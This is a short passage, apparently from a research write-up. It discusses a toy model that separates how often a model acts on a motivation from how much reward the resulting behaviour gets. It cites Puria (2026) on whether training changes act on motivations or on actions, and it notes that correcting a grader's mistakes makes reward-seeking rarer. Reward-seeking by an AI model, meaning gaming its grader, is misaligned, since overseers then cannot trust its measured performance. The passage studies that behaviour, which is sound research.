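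The equations also distinguish how often a model acts on a motivation from how much reward the resulting behaviour receives. In *Puria's Shortform*, Puria (2026) uses this distinction to ask whether a change in training acts on a model's motivations or on its actions, and cautions that the effects on motivations are hard to predict. For example, correcting a grader's mistakes first changes the reward. In the toy model, if the correction brings s below l from the start, reward-seeking becomes rarer regardless of the number of environments.
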